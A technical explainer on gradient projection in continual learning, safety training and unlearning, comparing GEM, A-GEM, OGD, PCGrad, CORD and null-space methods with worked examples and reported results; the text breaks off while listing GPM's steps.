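# Gradient projection in continual learning and safety training: what it protects and what it discards

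## Gradient conflict and what projection removes

Gradient projection is a technique for training a neural network on one objective while limiting the damage to another. At each training step, it compares the update for one objective with the directions that affect the other and removes the overlap. Researchers developed it for continual learning, the study of models that learn a sequence of tasks. They have since applied it to the safety training of language models, to the fine-tuning of models that are already safe, and to unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a model. The geometry is the same in every case, and protecting one objective always removes part of the training signal for the other when the two overlap.

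### Training steps, forgetting and the alignment tax

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a language model number in the billions. A loss function scores those weights on some body of data, and a lower loss means better performance. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, and so points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

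θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number.

This rule does not account for what the network learned earlier. A network that learns one task and then trains on a second in the ordinary way typically ends with weights that suit only the second. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, describe this "catastrophic forgetting" as the default behaviour of deep networks. Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent new learning. Researchers therefore describe a tension between stability, keeping what the network learned, and plasticity, remaining able to learn something new.

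Language models have a version of the same problem. A model first acquires broad abilities from a large body of text, and a developer then trains it further on examples of safe behaviour. If its mathematics or coding gets worse in the process, that loss of general capability is called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the term more broadly, to include development effort and delay before release as well. Projection addresses only the capability loss, which the essay calls a performance tax and which can be negative.

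The size of the tax varies a great deal. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that a long prompt of example conversations improved the behaviour of large models with little or no loss of ability. A prompt doesn't change the weights, though, so no gradients could interfere. When *Safety Tax* (2025) tested safety training on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09% with one safety dataset and by 30.91% with another, which restored safety more effectively. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that a loss is unavoidable. Interfering gradients are only one possible cause. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also list the choice of data, poorly calibrated refusals and optimizer settings, none of which projection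 addresses.

### Conflict as a negative inner product

Suppose two losses depend on the same weights. Write a for the gradient of the protected objective, the one that projection shields, and b for the gradient of the projected objective, the one whose update projection cuts. If the weights move by −ηg, for any update g, then for small η the protected loss changes by approximately

−η (a·g)

where a·g is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. A step on b alone therefore changes the protected loss by −η (a·b), a derivation that *Recon* (2023) gives for pairs of tasks. If a·b is positive, training on one objective also helps the other. If it is negative, each step on b raises the protected loss, and the gradients conflict. Since a·b = ‖a‖‖b‖ cos φ, where ‖a‖ is the length of a and φ is the angle between the gradients, conflict simply means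 an angle wider than 90 degrees. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply the same expansion to the safety training of reasoning models. The leading term of the tax from a single step is −η times the inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients.

Conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that adding conflicting gradients still lowers the sum of the losses. They hypothesize that conflict does damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and strong curvature, so that one task dominates the step and a linear estimate overstates the step's benefit. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) later counted conflicts during ordinary joint training and found that their presence correlated poorly with performance. Both papers study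 settings where every task stays in training. When tasks are learned in sequence, the update may include no term for the old task, and then nothing offsets a conflicting step.

To remove the conflict, subtract from b the multiple of a that leaves a remainder at right angles to a. Setting a·(b − ka) = 0 gives k = a·b / ‖a‖², and hence

b′ = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a

The subtracted piece is called the removed component. It is an opposing component if following it would raise the protected loss, and an aligned component if following it would lower that loss. Conflict-only projection subtracts it only when a·b is negative, while full projection subtracts it at every step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, a method for training agents on two objectives at once, prove that the conflict-only rule makes the smallest change to b that stops it from opposing a. The resulting guarantee is first-order,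 meaning that it holds only for steps small enough that the loss is approximately linear.

### An example with two weights

For example, a network with two weights might have a protected gradient a = (1, 0) and another gradient b = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and a·b = −0.6. An objective's first-order progress is the fall in its loss per unit of learning rate for a very small step, which equals the inner product of its gradient with the update. If the update used only one objective's gradient, that objective would make progress of 1.0.

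Adding the gradients gives the update (0.4, 0.8) and progress of 0.4 on each objective. Projection turns b into b′ = (0, 0.8), which makes the combined update (1, 0.8). Progress on the protected objective rises to its full 1.0, while progress on the other drops to 0.04, because b′ contributes 0.64 and the unchanged a subtracts 0.6. With gradients of equal length, a cosine below about −0.62 would make the projected objective's loss rise. Yu, Wang and colleagues warn more generally that the unprotected loss is not guaranteed to fall.

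When the gradients agree, as with b = (0.6, 0.8), plain addition yields progress of 1.6 on each objective. Full projection again reduces b to (0, 0.8), which lowers progress to 1.0 on the protected objective and 1.24 on the other, even though b would not have harmed the protected objective.

| Update | Conflict: protected / projected | Agreement: protected / projected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, a + b | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
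| Conflict-only projection, with a added | 1.0 / 0.04 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Full projection, with a added | 1.0 / 0.04 | 1.0 / 1.24 |
| b alone | −0.6 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 1.0 |
| b alone, after full projection | 0 / 0.64 | 0 / 0.64 |

The bottom two rows describe sequential training, where the update contains no protected gradient and projection can only hold the old loss level.

In the conflict column, total progress rises from 0.8 under addition to 1.04 under projection, but only because the projected update is 43% longer. At equal length, plain addition makes more total progress. PCGrad, the method of Yu, Kumar and colleagues, projects each of two conflicting gradients off the other and so favours neither. When the gradients have equal length, its update points in the same direction as the plain sum but is longer. Here it is (0.64, 1.28), exactly 1.6 times the sum.

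### The share that survives

The 0.64 in the example is an instance of a general formula. Before projection, b makes progress of ‖b‖² on its own objective. Afterwards the surviving part makes

b·b′ = ‖b‖² sin²φ

so projection leaves the projected gradient a share sin²φ of its own first-order progress. At 90 degrees it loses nothing. At 120 degrees it keeps three quarters, and at 180 degrees nothing remains. Because the formula ignores the sign of the cosine, full projection discards as much at 60 degrees, where the gradients agree, as at 120. With several protected gradients, φ becomes the angle between b and the protected subspace, the set of directions those gradients span. Every direction added to that subspace leaves the share the same or makes it smaller.

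Measured gradient conflicts can be quite mild. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with that of a safety objective. The cosine was 0.02 for benign data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Even at −0.16, projection removes only 2.6% of the progress on the user's task. This small change can still matter greatly for safety because the gradients may differ in length. At that cosine, adding the two gradients without projection raises the safety loss once the user's gradient is more than 6.25 times as long as the safety gradient.

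How often gradients conflict is less informative, because two gradients with random, unrelated directions would have a negative cosine about half the time. In a log from training a shopping agent, Yu, Wang and colleagues found a negative cosine between the reward gradient and the distillation gradient (which pulls the model towards a teacher's token probabilities) in 48.2% of mini-batches.

### Slower learning, unreachable solutions and lost transfer

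Learning slows because each step makes less progress. If the angle in the example persisted, b′ alone would need about 1.56 times as many steps to make the progress that b makes. More computation or a larger learning rate can make up for this, though the first-order guarantee is less reliable for larger steps. Yu, Kumar and colleagues note that convergence could in theory become slow when the cosine stays near −1, but they did not observe this in practice.

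If projection makes a solution unreachable, more computation does not help. Suppose a method permanently forbids movement along (1, 0). The first weight then never changes, so training cannot reach a solution that needs a different value for that weight. Hess and colleagues describe how this effect accumulates under orthogonal projection, with each new task learned in a smaller subspace than the one before.

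Conflict-only projection can rule out solutions as well. At the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients are equal and opposite, so projection removes b entirely. If the update still includes a, training moves away from this minimum toward the protected objective's optimum. If the update is b′ alone, training stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if that point is a poor compromise.

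When the gradients agree, as in the example's agreement column, full projection loses transfer between tasks. Forward transfer occurs when old learning helps a new task, and backward transfer occurs when new learning improves an old one. Full projection rules out first-order backward transfer by construction. In the example, the protected objective loses 0.6 of improvement and the other objective loses 0.36. Conflict-only projection avoids this loss by keeping the aligned component.

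It is less clear whether the aligned component is worth keeping in practice. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained shopping agents with a distillation weight of 0.001, and the success rate without projection was 55.75%. When they protected the reward objective, the rate was 59.35% with conflict-only projection and 62.65% with full projection. When they protected distillation, it was 58.35% with conflict-only projection and 38.90% with full projection. Gradient size could partly explain the difference, because protecting the reward removes part of a tiny distillation gradient, while protecting distillation removes part of the full-strength reward gradient. But the same should be true at a weight of 0.005, where all four variants scored between 61.25% and 62.10%. Each figure comes from a single training seed, so the drop to 38.90% may be partly due to chance.

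### Which objective bears the cost

The formula is neutral about which gradient plays the part of a. That choice decides whether a conflict costs capability or safety.

| Use | Protected objective | Projected objective | Likely cost in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Old tasks | New task | The model learns the new task slowly or incompletely |
| Safety training | General capability | Safety | Safe behaviour is weaker |
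| Fine-tuning a safe model | Safety | The user's task | Task performance is lower |
| Unlearning | Retained knowledge | Forgetting | Some of the chosen data remains |

The main projection rules, including GEM, A-GEM and OGD, come from continual learning and project a new task's gradient against gradients from old tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to safety training. They estimate capability gradients from a small sample of general data, called the reference data, and remove from every safety gradient the component in the subspace those gradients span. Evaluating such a method requires safety scores as well as the alignment tax, since any shortfall would appear in the safety scores.

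Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that projection can remove much of the safety gradient when it conflicts severely with the reasoning gradient. They therefore compute the reasoning gradient from the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety signal, but the projection no longer protects performance on the excluded examples, which safety training is most likely to harm.

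Yi and colleagues reverse the roles, putting safety ahead of the customer's task when the two conflict. A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. In their tests on a sentiment-classification task, accuracy was slightly lower, averaging 93.71%, against 94.29% for fine-tuning with no safeguard.

Unlearning uses a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should keep. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. *UNO* (2025) explains that this may delete retained knowledge when the gradients of the two sets overlap. A step that raises the forget loss then tends to raise the retain loss too, so the two objectives conflict. *GRU* (2025) applies the conflict-only rule, making the smallest change to the unlearning gradient that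 stops it from opposing the retain gradient. This removes the most from the update when the forget data is most entangled with what the model should keep.

Unlearning does not always follow the pattern in the table. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) handles a series of deletion requests and builds its protected subspaces from past forget sets. Projection removes part of the newest request's update to protect earlier deletions, while a weighted retain term in the loss serves to preserve the knowledge that the model should keep.

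## Projecting against the gradients of the protected objective

The projection formula needs a gradient for the protected objective. In continual learning this gradient is hard to get because the data for the old tasks is usually gone when a new task arrives. There may also be many old tasks whose gradients point in different directions. GEM, A-GEM and OGD each store information from every old task and use it to constrain later updates. PCGrad instead trains all tasks together and projects their gradients against one another.

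### GEM: one constraint for each old task

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store a small number of examples from each task. At every training step, GEM computes the new task's gradient b. It also computes a gradient aₖ for each old task k, using that task's stored examples and the current weights. If every inner product aₖ·b is zero or positive, b passes through unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces b with the closest vector z that opposes none of the old gradients:

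minimize ½‖z − b‖² subject to aₖ·z ≥ 0 for every old task k

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solved directly, it has one variable for each weight, or 1.1 million in one of the networks tested. An equivalent "dual" problem has only one variable for each old task, and its solution has the form

b′ = b + Σ vₖaₖ, with every vₖ ≥ 0

where the multipliers vₖ are the ones that make b′ as short as possible. With a single old task, this reduces to the conflict-only projection formula. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, later corrected the original derivation of the dual problem.

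The original goal was to keep the loss on each old task's stored examples from exceeding its value at the end of the previous task. GEM replaces this with a condition on each step, which avoids having to store the old network. The new condition is stricter because training cannot undo an earlier improvement on an old task to make progress on the new one. It is also looser, because small increases in the old loss can build up over many steps without triggering a correction.

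Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected that training directly on the stored examples would overfit them, and they noted that holding the old predictions fixed would rule out backward transfer. GEM instead uses inequality constraints, which allow the old losses to fall. They also found that it helped to add a constant γ to every multiplier, and they chose γ = 0.5 by parameter search on all three benchmarks. This adds half of each old gradient to the projected update, so GEM also does some direct training on stored examples, or replay. Its backward transfer therefore doesn't come from projection alone.

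In one benchmark, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After a single pass through the data, the network's average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 53% without protection, and 83% when it trained on shuffled data from all the tasks. With GEM, accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points as the network learned later ones. With five passes per task, accuracy on old tasks fell by 2 points with GEM and by 40 points without protection.

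GEM's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of reference data. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples in total to 65.4% with 5,120. The digit experiments also used 5,120 examples, about a quarter of all their training images. GEM was also slow because it computes a separate gradient for every old task at each step. Training on the rotated digits took 135 seconds, compared with 11 seconds without protection.

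### A-GEM: one averaged constraint

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced GEM's separate constraints with a single one. At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks and computes the gradient a on that batch. The update only has to avoid opposing a, so the quadratic program has a closed-form solution, which is the conflict-only projection formula with a as the protected gradient.

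A-GEM needs only one extra gradient per step, however many old tasks there are, and it projects the gradient less often than GEM. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated, GEM's constraints were violated at almost every step, while A-GEM's violation rate levelled off much lower. GEM's high rate would be expected if the signs of the inner products behaved like coin flips, because with ten old tasks all ten would be positive only once in 1,024 steps on average.

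However, averaging the old gradients can hide a conflict with one of them. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new task has the gradient (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. The old gradients average to (0.5, 0.5), whose inner product with the new gradient is +0.1. A-GEM therefore leaves the update alone, even though it raises the first task's loss. The same problem affects any method that protects "general capability" through one averaged gradient, since an improvement in something else could hide a decline in coding.

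In practice, Chaudhry and colleagues found little difference in average accuracy between GEM and A-GEM. On 17 tasks of digits with scrambled pixels, GEM reached 89.5% and A-GEM 89.1%, compared with 47.9% for unprotected training. On CIFAR-100, GEM reached 61.2%, A-GEM 62.3% and unprotected training 42.9%. On the worst-affected CIFAR task, accuracy on the stored examples fell by 5 percentage points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. Accuracy on test images fell by 14 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM, so GEM's stronger guarantee for individual tasks mostly protected the stored examples themselves.

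Averaging worked better than a variant that enforced the constraint of one randomly chosen old task at each step, which reached only 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

In Chaudhry and colleagues' measurements, A-GEM trained about 7 times faster than GEM on the digits (477 seconds against 3,442) and about 12 times faster on CIFAR-100 (449 seconds against 5,238), though they describe it as about 100 times faster.

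### OGD: orthogonality to stored output gradients

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients instead of examples. When a task ends, OGD takes a sample of its training examples and computes how the network's output for each one depends on the weights. The output in question is the logit of the correct class, meaning the raw score that the network gives that class before converting scores into probabilities. OGD turns these gradients into a set of mutually perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂, … by subtracting from each new gradient its overlap with the earlier ones. On later tasks, every update loses its component along every stored vector:

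b′ = b − Σ (b·vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

This is full projection, which makes sense here because the protected quantity is an output rather than a loss. A step in either direction along an output's gradient changes the old prediction, whereas a step along a loss gradient is harmful only in the direction that raises the loss.

Farajtabar and colleagues prefer output gradients because loss gradients carry little information once training has succeeded. By the chain rule, an example's loss gradient is the sum of its output gradients weighted by the prediction errors. These errors are near zero when the network classifies the example confidently and correctly, which shrinks the loss gradient but not the output gradients. A few examples that the network still gets wrong can therefore dominate an averaged loss gradient.

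OGD stores gradients instead of old data, which helps when the data is private. But without the data it cannot recompute those gradients as the weights change, whereas GEM and A-GEM recompute theirs at every step. OGD therefore relies on the weights staying close to where they were when each task ended. Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD performed worse with large learning rates, sometimes worse than A-GEM.

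They compared the methods on sequences of five tasks. The averages below are over all five tasks at the end of training.

| Benchmark | Unprotected | A-GEM | OGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 79.6% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Rotated digits | 83.4% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Two digit classes per task | 94.3% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

OGD had a clear advantage only on the third benchmark, where A-GEM did slightly worse than no protection. On the newest task, where a loss of plasticity should appear, OGD trailed A-GEM by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1 percentage points. These gaps are similar to the variation between runs.

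Projection interfered little with new learning, partly because the protected subspace was small compared with the network. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, so by the fifth task it had ruled out at most 800 directions in a space of roughly 90,000 weights. A gradient pointing in a random direction would lose less than 1% of its first-order progress. Gradients from related tasks overlap more than random ones do, so the actual reduction was probably larger.

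The comparison also favoured OGD by allowing it more memory. Both methods could store 200 items, but OGD stored gradients, which have an entry for every weight, while the other method stored images of 784 pixels.

### PCGrad: projection in both directions

At each step, PCGrad computes a gradient for every task in the current batch and compares each one with the others in random order. Whenever the inner product is negative, it removes the component of the gradient being modified that lies along the other task's original gradient. The update is the sum of the modified gradients, and PCGrad stores nothing between steps. Because every task stays in training, there are no old tasks, and the natural alternative is a weighted sum of the losses (scalarization) rather than unprotected sequential training.

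Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step. The cosine between the gradients must satisfy

cos φ ≤ −2‖a‖‖b‖ / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

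the loss must curve strongly, and the learning rate must be above a certain threshold. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough. If they have equal length, they must be exactly opposed. Under this condition, PCGrad makes no more first-order progress on the summed loss than plain addition does. Any advantage in the theorem therefore comes from curvature, because the ordinary step overshoots. This is a different justification from the one behind GEM, whose guarantee depends on steps being small.

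With three or more tasks, the result can depend on the order of projection. Suppose PCGrad projects a task's gradient (−0.8, −0.6) off (1, 0) and then off (0.6, 0.8). The result is (0.288, −0.216), but in the reverse order it is (0, 0.168). Both results have a negative inner product with the original gradient, so following either would raise that task's loss. GEM's quadratic program would return zero here, since no direction helps this task without hurting one of the others. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) makes the related criticism that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that the importance of random ordering suggests removing the conflicting part may not always be correct.

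PCGrad still performed well in the original experiments. With CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, Yu, Kumar and colleagues report 71% accuracy for one shared network trained with PCGrad and 67.7% for separate networks. On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, PCGrad solved about 70%, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of them. Training each task separately eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 15 million more samples.

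Yu, Kumar and colleagues also tested whether keeping aligned components helps, by comparing PCGrad with a method that pushes the cosines between task gradients towards zero. PCGrad performed much better, but this is only indirect evidence, because the other method changes the training loss as well as how gradients are combined.

### The cost of each rule

| Rule | Kept between steps | Gradients computed per step | Gradient-sized vectors in memory | Aligned component |
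|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples from every old task | One for the new task and one per old task | One per task | Kept |
| A-GEM | Examples from every old task | Two | Two | Kept |
| OGD | Output gradients from every old task | One | One per stored gradient, plus the current one | Removed |
| PCGrad | Nothing | One per task | One per task | Kept |

These differences are much larger for language models. A single gradient for a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A-GEM would need to hold one more gradient than ordinary training, and GEM would need to hold 19 more on the last of 20 tasks. OGD's 200 stored gradients would take up 1.2 terabytes for a single task, which is one reason later methods such as GPM store a compact subspace for each layer instead.

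### Inequality and equality constraints

GEM and A-GEM impose inequality constraints, so an update may lower an old loss but not raise it, while OGD's equality constraints forbid both. The table compares first-order progress under the two kinds of constraint for two old tasks with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new task with gradient (−0.6, 0.8). Both kinds use the same loss gradients here.

| Rule | Update | New task | Old task 1 | Old task 2 |
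|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| One averaged inequality (A-GEM) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| One inequality per task (GEM) | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One equality per task (full projection) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full projection stops learning because the two equality constraints use up both available dimensions. GEM blocks only the harmful part of the update and keeps the benefit to the second old task. A real network has far more weights than constraints, so a complete halt is unlikely, but GEM still makes at least as much first-order progress as full projection on the new task and on every old task. Every update that satisfies the equalities also satisfies the inequalities, so GEM's projected gradient is at least as close to b as full projection's. Under both rules, first-order progress on the new task equals the squared length of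 the projected gradient, and the closer vector is also the longer one.

Any advantage of equality constraints must come from something this argument leaves out. The argument assumes exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, both gradients are estimated from small batches, and some of their apparent agreement is noise. An inequality rule keeps noise that looks helpful and removes noise that looks harmful. Equality constraints also protect old predictions when there is no reliable loss gradient for them, as in OGD.

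Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, project only some updates. Their method, SFAO, keeps a buffer of past gradients for each layer. At every step, it compares the new gradient with a random sample from the buffer and finds the highest cosine. If this exceeds a threshold, which they set between 0.80 and 0.95, the layer accepts the update unchanged. If it is below about zero, the layer makes no update. In between, SFAO applies full projection, which removes the component the new gradient shares with the past ones.

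The rule for accepting updates checks only the highest cosine between the new gradient and the sampled gradients, so it can accept an update that opposes some of them. If the buffer contains (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), a new gradient of (1, 0) has a highest cosine of 1 and passes unchanged, although its cosine with the second stored gradient is −0.6. Singh and colleagues argue that an accepted update opposes none of the sampled gradients, but the method would have to check the lowest cosine to support that claim.

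SFAO's main practical benefit is lower memory use. On five tasks of scrambled digits, it used 155 megabytes, while the paper's version of OGD, which had no comparable limit on storage, used 7,278. On CIFAR-100, where OGD's storage was also capped, SFAO used slightly more memory than OGD.

SFAO's accuracy results are mixed. Singh and colleagues report that it had lower average accuracy than OGD on scrambled digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every threshold in their main comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SFAO averaged about 26% over ten tasks and OGD about 21%. SFAO retained earlier tasks better but learned the newest one less well, reaching 26.3% on it against 45.5% for OGD.

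### CORD: a direct comparison of the two rules

The experiments with A-GEM and OGD cannot show whether aligned components are worth keeping, because the methods differ in too many other ways. OGD stores output gradients, while A-GEM recomputes loss gradients. CORD allows a cleaner test because Yu, Wang and colleagues hold the losses fixed and vary only which gradient they protect and when they project the other one.

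The agents are based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, and are trained on two objectives. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for completing a task. Distillation trains it to match a teacher, which is the same model with access to written advice about the task. The update is G₁ + λG₂, where G₁ is the reward gradient, G₂ is the distillation gradient, and λ is the mixing weight. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has up to 15 actions to find and buy a product that meets every requirement in an instruction. Each figure below is the success rate on 500 fixed tasks after 150 training iterations, averaged over four evaluation passes.

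| Protected gradient | Projection | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.75% | 56.75% |
| Reward | Conflict-only | 59.35% | 61.85% |
| Reward | Full | 62.65% | 61.25% |
| Distillation | Conflict-only | 58.35% | 61.90% |
| Distillation | Full | 38.90% | 62.10% |
| Neither (PCGrad) | Conflict-only, both gradients | 63.10% | 58.85% |

Of the eight direct results for CORD, seven lie between 58.35% and 62.65%, and keeping the aligned component has no consistent effect among them. When the reward gradient was protected, full projection did 3.3 percentage points better than conflict-only projection at the lower weight and 0.6 points worse at the higher one. PCGrad had the best score at the lower weight and the worst of any projection method at the higher weight.

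The protected side, the trigger for projection and the mixing weight interact because the two gradients differ in size. Let φ be the angle between them. When projection occurs, the length of the removed component is

λ‖G₂‖ |cos φ| if the reward gradient is protected
‖G₁‖ |cos φ| if the distillation gradient is protected

Protecting the reward removes part of the weighted distillation gradient, so a small λ makes the correction small too. Protecting distillation removes part of the reward gradient, and λ has no effect on how much. In related runs on household tasks, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1% as long as the reward gradient. At that ratio, protecting distillation removes about 100 times as much as protecting the reward does.

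The trigger determines how often projection acts on an update. Yu, Wang and colleagues logged 2,741 gradient pairs while training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, without projection, and 1,322 of them (48.2%) conflicted. If the 3B agents had a similar conflict rate, conflict-only projection would act on about half as many updates as full projection.

When distillation is the protected objective, full projection also removes the reward gradient's entire component along the distillation direction, so only λG₂ moves the model that way. At λ = 0.001 this movement is very slow, even when the reward gradient has a large component in the same direction. Raising λ to 0.005 makes it five times as fast for the same gradients. This could explain why performance collapsed to 38.90% only at the lower weight, but the experiment does not establish it.

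All of these comparisons are uncertain because they rely on a single training seed. The reported standard deviations, between 0.74 and 1.59 points, reflect only repeated evaluation of the same trained model. Yu, Wang and colleagues also report one of the same configurations (reward protected, conflict-only projection, λ = 0.005) in a separate set of runs, where its success rate was 55.55%, compared with 61.85% in the table above. This 6.3-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

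In another measurement that supports this, they started from one 3B checkpoint and applied a single update under each rule to the same conflicting batch, with λ = 0.001. Protecting the reward gradient had the same effect on token probabilities as plain addition, to within measurement precision. Tiny differences could still add up in a consistent direction over a full training run, or they could make two runs diverge randomly. Only repeated training with several seeds would distinguish these possibilities.

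With reinforcement learning alone, the agent succeeded on 59.2% of WebShop tasks. Adding distillation at λ = 0.001 lowered this to 55.75%, and conflict-only protection of the reward brought it back to 59.35%. Here projection seems to have limited the damage from distillation without improving much on reinforcement learning alone.

Yu, Wang and colleagues also added conflict-only reward protection to three existing training recipes. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success rose by 1.5, 15.9 and 3.9 percentage points. On WebShop, two recipes improved by 3.6 and 3.9 points, and the third fell by 0.3. In the recipe that gained 15.9 points, the teacher's scores drop out of the gradient, so the "distillation" term makes the agent's sampled tokens more likely regardless of how the teacher scores them. That gain shows that projection can limit the harm from an uninformative term,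 but it provides little evidence about combining two useful ones.

CORD requires separate gradients for the two objectives, which made the model-update stage 1.78 times as long in a timing test. Generating the agents' attempts takes most of the training time, so the estimated increase for a whole iteration was about 20%.

The benefit may also depend on batch size. In a short ALFWorld experiment, Yu, Wang and colleagues used conflict-only projection and continued training from one checkpoint with different batch sizes.

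| Batch size | No projection | Reward protected | Distillation protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52.52% | 57.46% | 49.22% |
| 64 | 59.11% | 57.33% | 61.03% |
| 128 | 61.81% | 58.10% | 55.86% |

Protecting the reward helped with the smallest batches, but plain addition did best with the largest. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so some of the conflict that projection removed at size 32 may have been noise. However, the number of training episodes was fixed, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. These runs again used a single seed.

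## Projecting into the null space of earlier layer inputs

OWM, Adam-NSCL and GPM protect old outputs with much less storage than OGD, because the inputs that reach a layer determine which weight changes can affect that layer's output.

### From inputs to gradients

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, which has m rows (one per output) and n columns (one per input). Write δ for the error vector, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to each output. The gradient for one example is then

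G = δxᵀ

so every row of G is a multiple of x. Over a batch, every row is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs and therefore lies in their span. Convolutional layers follow the same rule, with small image patches in place of x.

If the weights change by ΔW, the layer's output for an old input x changes by ΔWx. This is zero when every row of ΔW is at right angles to x. The weight changes that meet this condition for all old inputs form the null space. To stay inside it, take a matrix M whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old inputs, and subtract the gradient's part in that span:

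G′ = G − GMMᵀ

This method is full projection with a separate protected subspace for each layer. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, each stored direction has 784 entries, compared with 78,400 for a gradient.

*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li et al., 2021) proves that this protection holds for steps of any size, whereas OGD offers only a first-order guarantee. The first layer receives the data itself, so an update in the null space of the old data leaves the layer's output on that data exactly unchanged. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to it and each later layer, up to the final output.

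In practice, an exact null space rarely exists, because activations from thousands of examples together have at least a small component in every direction. Each method therefore needs a rule for deciding which directions matter.

### OWM, Adam-NSCL and GPM

All three methods can be described with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix of old inputs. The SVD finds perpendicular directions and orders them by energy, which is the sum of the old inputs' squared components along each direction. A direction with singular value s has energy s².

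Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, introduced orthogonal weights modification, or OWM. It multiplies each update by the matrix

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where the columns of A are old inputs, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Along a direction with singular value s, this leaves a fraction α/(s² + α) of the update. OWM thus blocks heavily used directions almost completely and lightly used ones only in part. It avoids storing A by updating P from the mean input of each batch, although protecting a mean does not protect every input behind it. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a problem in OWM's derivation and significant accuracy gains from resolving it.

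Zeng and colleagues used OWM to teach a classifier 1,000 categories of photographs one at a time. It reached 75.24% accuracy, compared with 78.31% for joint training and 4.27% for sequential training without OWM. However, only the classifier learned sequentially, on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) used OWM to train a whole convolutional network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

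Adam-NSCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, averages the matrix xxᵀ over all examples seen so far. The size of this matrix does not depend on the number of examples. After each task, Adam-NSCL takes the matrix's SVD and allows updates along every direction whose singular value is below a chosen multiple of the smallest one. It then projects the Adam optimizer's steps onto these directions. Projecting only the gradient would not be enough, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which could move the step back into protected directions.

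GPM, introduced by Saha and colleagues, works as follows:

1. After the first task, pass 100 to 300 random training examples through the network and record each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
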